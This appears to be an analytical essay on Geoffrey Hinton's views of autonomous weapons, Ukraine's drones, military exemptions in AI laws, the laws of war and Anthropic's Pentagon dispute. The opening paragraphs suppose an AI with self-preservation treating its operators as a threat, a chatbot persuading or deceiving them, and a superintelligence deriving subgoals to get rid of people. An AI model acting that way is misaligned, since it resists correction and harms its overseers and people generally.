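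The designers of an autonomous weapon would deliberately give it the goal of self-preservation. Hinton said that anyone who built a battle robot would want it to survive, and would give it something like fear so that it ran away from a bigger robot. If the robot treated its operators as a threat, it would have weapons and training in how to survive attacks, whereas a chatbot that resisted its operators would have to persuade or deceive them.

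This applies poorly to the drones that armies use now, because software that only recognises tanks doesn't form plans about its own survival. The danger would come from much more capable systems, particularly if an army put one in command of many weapons. Hinton has also said that an AI much cleverer than people could wipe out humanity "just by talking to us". If so, keeping weapons away from such an AI would not save anyone for long, though keeping them away from less capable systems might make an early failure far less deadly.

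Armies could also lose control without any superintelligence, which is a more ordinary and more immediate danger than Hinton's. Asaro imagines two countries whose automated border defences encounter each other by accident and start shooting. Each system would be doing what its designers intended, and they could begin a war before any politician had decided on one.

Hinton's ranking of AI risks has changed. In 2017 he considered killer robots a greater threat than machine intelligence, which made sense while he thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away. By 2023 he thought it might take 20 years or less. His statements since then don't rank the risks clearly. Fortune (2023) described unemployment as his biggest immediate worry and the military uses of AI as a longer-term one. In a June 2025 podcast interview, he said that autonomous weapons had always been an obvious risk and that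 he had been slower to recognize others, such as machines outsmarting people (The Singju Post, 2025). He still objects to the weapons but now spends more time on superintelligence.

### What he said about Ukraine

In an interview published by NBC News on 9 June 2026, Hinton said of the military use of AI, "I think it's more complicated than I used to think." *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI's role in warfare after Ukraine conflict* (Çıtak, 2026) gives his reason as that "Ukraine is surviving because of drones" and that it is hard to argue that one country should do without a technology that has become integral to modern war. He still called the situation "a mess".

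TechBriefly went slightly further, describing him as more open to military applications of AI. That seems fair, but neither outlet reports that he stopped supporting the treaty. Both relayed the same interview, so they count as one piece of evidence, which supports only a limited change of view. Hinton no longer thinks he can ask a country in Ukraine's position to give up AI weapons unilaterally.

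He could consistently believe this and still want a ban. The year before, on One Decision, he had already said that there was "no way" to stop the development of autonomous weapons. His one hope was still the precedent of chemical weapons, with each side saying, "I'm willing not to do it if you won't do it." Enemies can make that bargain without either side disarming first. He added that nobody was using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the American government had concluded in 2024 that Russia was using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops.

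The concession is a bigger problem for a treaty among willing states. If Ukraine joined one and Russia did not, Ukraine would have to give up autonomous weapons while Russia could still use them. Hinton would have to exempt Ukraine or wait for a treaty that Russia would sign.

The war in Ukraine is also a problem for Hinton's argument about body bags. Russia invaded a smaller country and accepted enormous casualties, while Ukraine used cheap drones to make up for its shortage of soldiers and shells. This is close to the last row of the table, except that the invader sent people. Hinton was thinking about how robots would help stronger countries, but in this war drones have greatly helped the weaker one. Russia has plenty of drones too, so they haven't given Ukraine a lasting advantage.

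### How autonomous are Ukraine's drones?

Most of the drones Ukraine depends on are not autonomous, so its dependence on them does not count against a ban on autonomous weapons. According to both reports of the June interview, Hinton himself noted that Ukraine's defence relies mainly on human pilots and a steady supply of munitions.

The pressure towards autonomy comes from jamming. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025), Ukraine's first drones were crude weapons that a pilot steered by radio from nearby. Each side then learned to block the other's signals, and a new model now stays useful for only two to six months before the enemy learns to counter it. One solution is to trail a thin fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which keeps the pilot in control. Another is software that steers the drone through the last few hundred metres to the pilot's chosen target, such as the module made by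 the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The 2017 letter would normally have allowed both.

Some drones may have gone further. Tangermann (2026), in *Russia Now Using Fully AI-Controlled Drones to Kill Ukrainian Civilians*, reports Ukrainian commanders' claims that an experimental AI system is piloting Russian drones that are attacking civilians. The commanders are a party to the war, and their claim is hard to check because a drone without a radio link may be choosing its own victims or flying to a target that someone set before the launch. Still, the claim is plausible, and the drones it describes are the kind of weapon that Hinton and his co-authors wanted to ban.

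*Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* (Amir, 2026) reports that the head of Ukraine's drone forces thinks humanity is "losing control" of AI weapons. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as next year. If he is right, AI does not lead them yet. So far Ukraine has survived mostly with weapons that a ban on lethal autonomous weapons would permit, and Hinton could have defended those drones in June without weakening his case for the treaty. That defence will get harder if Ukraine comes to depend on drones that find their own targets.

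### His statements in autumn 2026

Hinton's reported remarks since the summer have mostly been about other dangers. In September, according to Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026), he briefed American senators and told the Atlantic that even without a malicious owner, an AI might derive subgoals "that cause it to want to get rid of people". He did mention Vladimir Putin, but as someone who might give an AI nefarious goals. In a talk in Tenerife on 20 October, he urged developers to build a lasting concern for people into their systems, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). On 3 November, before a screening of a documentary about AI, he warned that without effective controls a large-scale incident could happen this year or next, according to a Chinese news site's report, *AI教父"发出重大灾难警告* (2026). In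 none of these remarks does he take back what he said about Ukraine or say where its government should stop.

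## Why Hinton objects to military exemptions in AI law

A parliament can restrict its own army's use of AI by passing a law, without a treaty. Several parliaments have recently passed or debated general laws on AI, but Hinton objects that these laws include a *military exemption*, a clause that excludes military, defence or national security uses.

### What he has said

Hinton expressed his distrust of defence departments as soon as he left Google. In May 2023 he told the Guardian that he tended to disagree with the American government's concerns about national security. According to Royle (2023), in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, he was sure the Defense Department thought that "the only safe hands for this stuff" were its own, and he added that it was the only group ever to have used nuclear weapons. He was guessing at the department's attitude. In PBS's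 *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, an interview from the same month, he said that many of the organisations developing AI were defence departments, which might not want "be nice to people" as the first rule.

At the Collision conference in Toronto on 19 June 2024, Hinton said that AI regulations "always have a little clause in them" excluding military uses, and that European regulations had one too, according to Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’* (2024). He concluded that defence departments "won't allow governments to rule out lethal autonomous weapons". CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) quotes him as saying of such weapons, "There isn't going to be any regulation there," at a press conference in Stockholm that December, three days before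 he received the Nobel Prize. Hemmadi's *Smarter-than-human digital beings ‘no longer science fiction,’ Hinton says in Nobel speech* (2024) reports that at the prize banquet he asked governments to give the design of new weapons "urgent and forceful attention".

Hinton gave the shortest version of his objection on the podcast The Diary of a CEO in June 2025, when he said that governments will regulate companies and people, "but they're not willing to regulate themselves". In The Singju Post's transcript, *Godfather of AI* (2025), the host, Steven Bartlett, then calls something "pretty crazy". He seems to mean that Europe has rules while its competitors have none.

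Taken literally, Hinton's sentence is too broad, because European governments did agree to regulate their own use of AI, except for military and national security purposes. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, binds police forces, border guards and welfare offices as well as companies, and some of its strictest rules limit police use of face recognition in public places.

### The clause in the EU AI Act

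Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether or not the system has been modified and "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it covers private contractors working for an army as well as the army itself.

The word "exclusively" makes the clause narrower than Hinton's summary of it. A company that offers the same product to civilian and military customers has to comply with the Act. But the clause also applies "in so far as" the purpose is military, so the Act can cover one use of a system and not another. Under Recital 24, part of the explanatory preamble, an army may use a civilian system for military purposes without following the Act. If the police or an aid agency takes over a military system, even temporarily, the Act applies and the new user has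 to make sure the system complies.

Suppose a company has an image-recognition model that it can train to find almost anything. A hospital wants to use it to find tumours in scans, and an army wants to use it to find tanks in drone footage.

| What happens | Does the EU AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells the hospital a version that finds tumours | Yes, and the company must comply |
| It sells the army a separate version that finds tanks | No |
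| It sells a single product to both customers | Yes for the product, no for the army's use of it |
| The army buys the hospital's version and retrains it on tanks | No for the army's use |
| The police borrow the army's version to find a burglar in a crowd | Yes, and the police must make sure it complies |
| An intelligence service borrows it to find a foreign spy | No |

In the 2024 text, most diagnostic software counts as high-risk, so the company has to manage the risks, check the quality of its training data, keep logs and design the system so that a person can oversee it. None of these duties apply to the army's separate version, even if the two share nearly all their code. Selling a single product to both customers would bring the army's copy under the same checks, but testing the model on scans shows very little about whether it can tell a tank from a tractor.

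In the last two rows of the table, the software and the crowd are the same, and whether the Act applies depends on the purpose of the surveillance. The Act doesn't define national security, so a government has some room to classify awkward police work as national security. Hinton mentions only military uses when he criticises the clause, but at Collision he called surveillance the most urgent danger from AI, according to Web Summit. The exemption also covers the security services that would do much of this surveillance, so it is a bigger problem for him than he has said.

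The drafting history partly supports his view that defence departments are behind such clauses. The European Commission excluded systems for exclusively military purposes in its first proposal in 2021, before any bargaining with governments. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, then widened the exemption to include defence and national security, but this doesn't show which ministries asked for the change.

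### Similar clauses elsewhere

Hinton said that AI regulations "always" contain a clause exempting military uses, and the best-known examples support his claim. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely. It also lets states exempt national security activities, on the understanding that these still respect international law and democratic institutions. South Korea's general AI law also excludes defence and national security systems.

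Canada's exemption is the most telling, because Hinton lives there and its government had the fewest excuses. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which Trudeau's government introduced in 2022, would not have applied to federal government institutions. A separate clause excluded any product, service or activity under the control of the defence minister, the head of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the chief of the Communications Security Establishment, the agency whose board Hinton declined to join. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Trudeau suspended Parliament. The EU and the Council of Europe can reply that defence is largely outside their powers, but the Canadian Parliament has full authority over the Canadian army. The government had told its foreign minister to work for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, yet it proposed no rules for its own forces. It didn't offer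 a separate bill for the army either, though ministers could argue that this one was meant for commerce.

### The case for the exemption

The EU defends the military exemption mainly on constitutional grounds, because under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". A law governing how the French army chooses its software would be open to challenge in court, and several governments would probably have refused to vote for it.

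This argument is good for armies but weaker for the companies that supply them. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about phone and internet records, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. It mattered that private telecoms companies were handling the data, and the phrase "regardless of the type of entity" in the AI Act seems designed to block the same reasoning. The EU also has rules on how governments buy defence equipment. Its European Defence Fund may not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over strikes on people, except for work on early warning and countermeasures. European legislators were therefore able to write at least one rule about these weapons, though it covers only the EU's own spending.

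The treaty also explains only why the EU doesn't regulate military AI. It doesn't stop national parliaments, such as those of France, Germany and Poland, from passing their own laws on it, and few, if any, have passed anything comparable to the AI Act. Hinton's charge that governments won't regulate themselves is stronger against those parliaments than against the EU.

Deleting the exemption wouldn't achieve much either. The AI Act is essentially a product-safety law, and lawmakers wrote its bans and its list of high-risk uses without weapons in mind. An engineer can reduce the risk that a diagnostic program harms patients, but a weapon is supposed to harm someone. An army would need different rules, for example on how to test a targeting system and who must approve its use. Such rules would not disarm anyone, so Hinton can still fully object to the exemption despite his second thoughts about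 Ukraine.

Supporters of the exemption also worry about falling behind. Hinton partly shares this worry when it comes to industry. He told One Decision that regulation does slow innovation, but that the public has to push politicians to regulate anyway, as it did over climate change. Public pressure is harder to apply to an army, because voters can't see what is in a classified targeting program the way they can see what a chatbot does to their children.

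### What the laws of war cover

International law already covers military AI. Recital 24 of the EU's AI Act calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI that armies use, especially where lethal force is involved. This chiefly means the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. These duties apply to every weapon, so a commander who sends a drone that can't tell a tank from a school bus into an area where there are school buses is already breaking the law.

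Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine, before using it, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

That safeguard is real but much weaker than the one the hospital gets. The state reviews its own weapon and doesn't have to publish the result, and only a minority of states are known to carry out such reviews regularly. The army's lawyers should review the company's model if it steers a drone into tanks. If it only marks tanks on an analyst's screen, they may decide that it isn't a weapon and needs no review, even though the army may then bomb what it marks. If an attack hits civilians, a court can punish a commander who intended that or knew it would happen.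 A commander who reasonably trusted faulty software has probably committed no crime, and the laws of war impose no fine on the company that wrote it.

The largest gap is on the question Hinton cares about most, whether a person must decide on each attack. No rule in the laws of war expressly requires this. Many lawyers think that the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage imply human judgment, but others think a machine that meets the standard is lawful. A witness to the House of Lords inquiry on AI weapons defended human control on practical grounds, which get weaker as the software improves. He could conceive of a system that was certain to pick the right target and hit it lawfully, but he said that no such system exists, so a person must have some control over the decision to use lethal force.

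In other evidence to the UK Parliament, a witness argued that if existing law is enough for any weapon that can satisfy the laws of war, Britain's enemies may lawfully build autonomous weapons and use them against Britain. He called that "military suicide". The laws of war limit how each side fights, but they don't prevent an arms race like the one Hinton described in Stockholm if the weapons are lawful.

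They also apply only to armed conflict. An intelligence service that searches its own country's cameras in peacetime is subject to human rights law and national legislation, which varies widely between countries.

### Promises by companies

Where the law sets few limits on military AI, suppliers have often set their own. After the protests over Project Maven in 2018, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated accepted international norms. DeepMind, its London laboratory, also pledged that year not to help make or use lethal autonomous weapons, according to Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*.

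*Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Fortune, 2025) reported that Google removed both prohibitions from its principles on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. He told Axios in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that he still thought nobody should have lethal autonomous weapons, but that some countries were building them and "that's just a reality". He later said that the company's principles had not changed, which is hard to reconcile with the removal of the prohibitions. Google later made a deal with the Pentagon, and a DeepMind employee who had tried to stop it resigned.

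In April 2025, CBS News reported in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* that Hinton "appears particularly disappointed" by Google's reversal. The broadcaster's paraphrase conveys his attitude but not his reasons. Two years earlier, he had explained why such a promise might not last. He told the Guardian, in the interview that Royle relays, that Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism, but that the law obliged it to serve its shareholders and not people in general.

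### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

A supplier can also write binding limits into its contract. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tried to do this when it sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The company supported other military work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, boasted that it had been the first AI startup to serve the military in a classified setting, and said that the country had to defend itself against China and Russia. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use for all legal purposes, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with the company, according to Fortune (2026).

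The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

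The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The argument has some merit, since no army wants a supplier that can change its software in the middle of a war. But a supplier needs that ability to enforce any limit on its model. If the ruling stands, AI companies will find it very hard to hold the Pentagon to such limits.

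### The American memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, Trump made the government's position general policy with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Agencies must also adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, so that the government depends less on any one company's consent.

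The speed of military adoption matters because slow adoption had offered some protection. On a 2025 Oxford Internet Institute podcast, a speaker described the big AI companies' move into defence and said she would be more worried if armies were adopting AI too quickly, because there were few regulations and no standards yet for what they were buying.

The memorandum does contain rules. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and clear lines of accountability under the chain of command. Agencies must report every year on how they govern AI, according to Hoodline's *Trump Fast Tracks Military AI, Vows It Will Not Trample Rights* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the administration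 supports constitutional rights and privacy only in words.

The most important order for autonomous weapons is to rewrite Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, within 90 days. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not ban these weapons, and its standard is looser than meaningful human control because the appropriate level of judgment might be very low for some weapons.

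The directive is the best counterexample to Hinton's claim, since it shows a government regulating itself in detail for more than a decade. But the Pentagon wrote the directive, grants exceptions to it and can replace it whenever a president asks. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so outsiders will not be able to read all of the new policy. Congress could put the requirement for human judgment into a statute, which the Pentagon could not rewrite by itself. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts also look to Congress for the next step.
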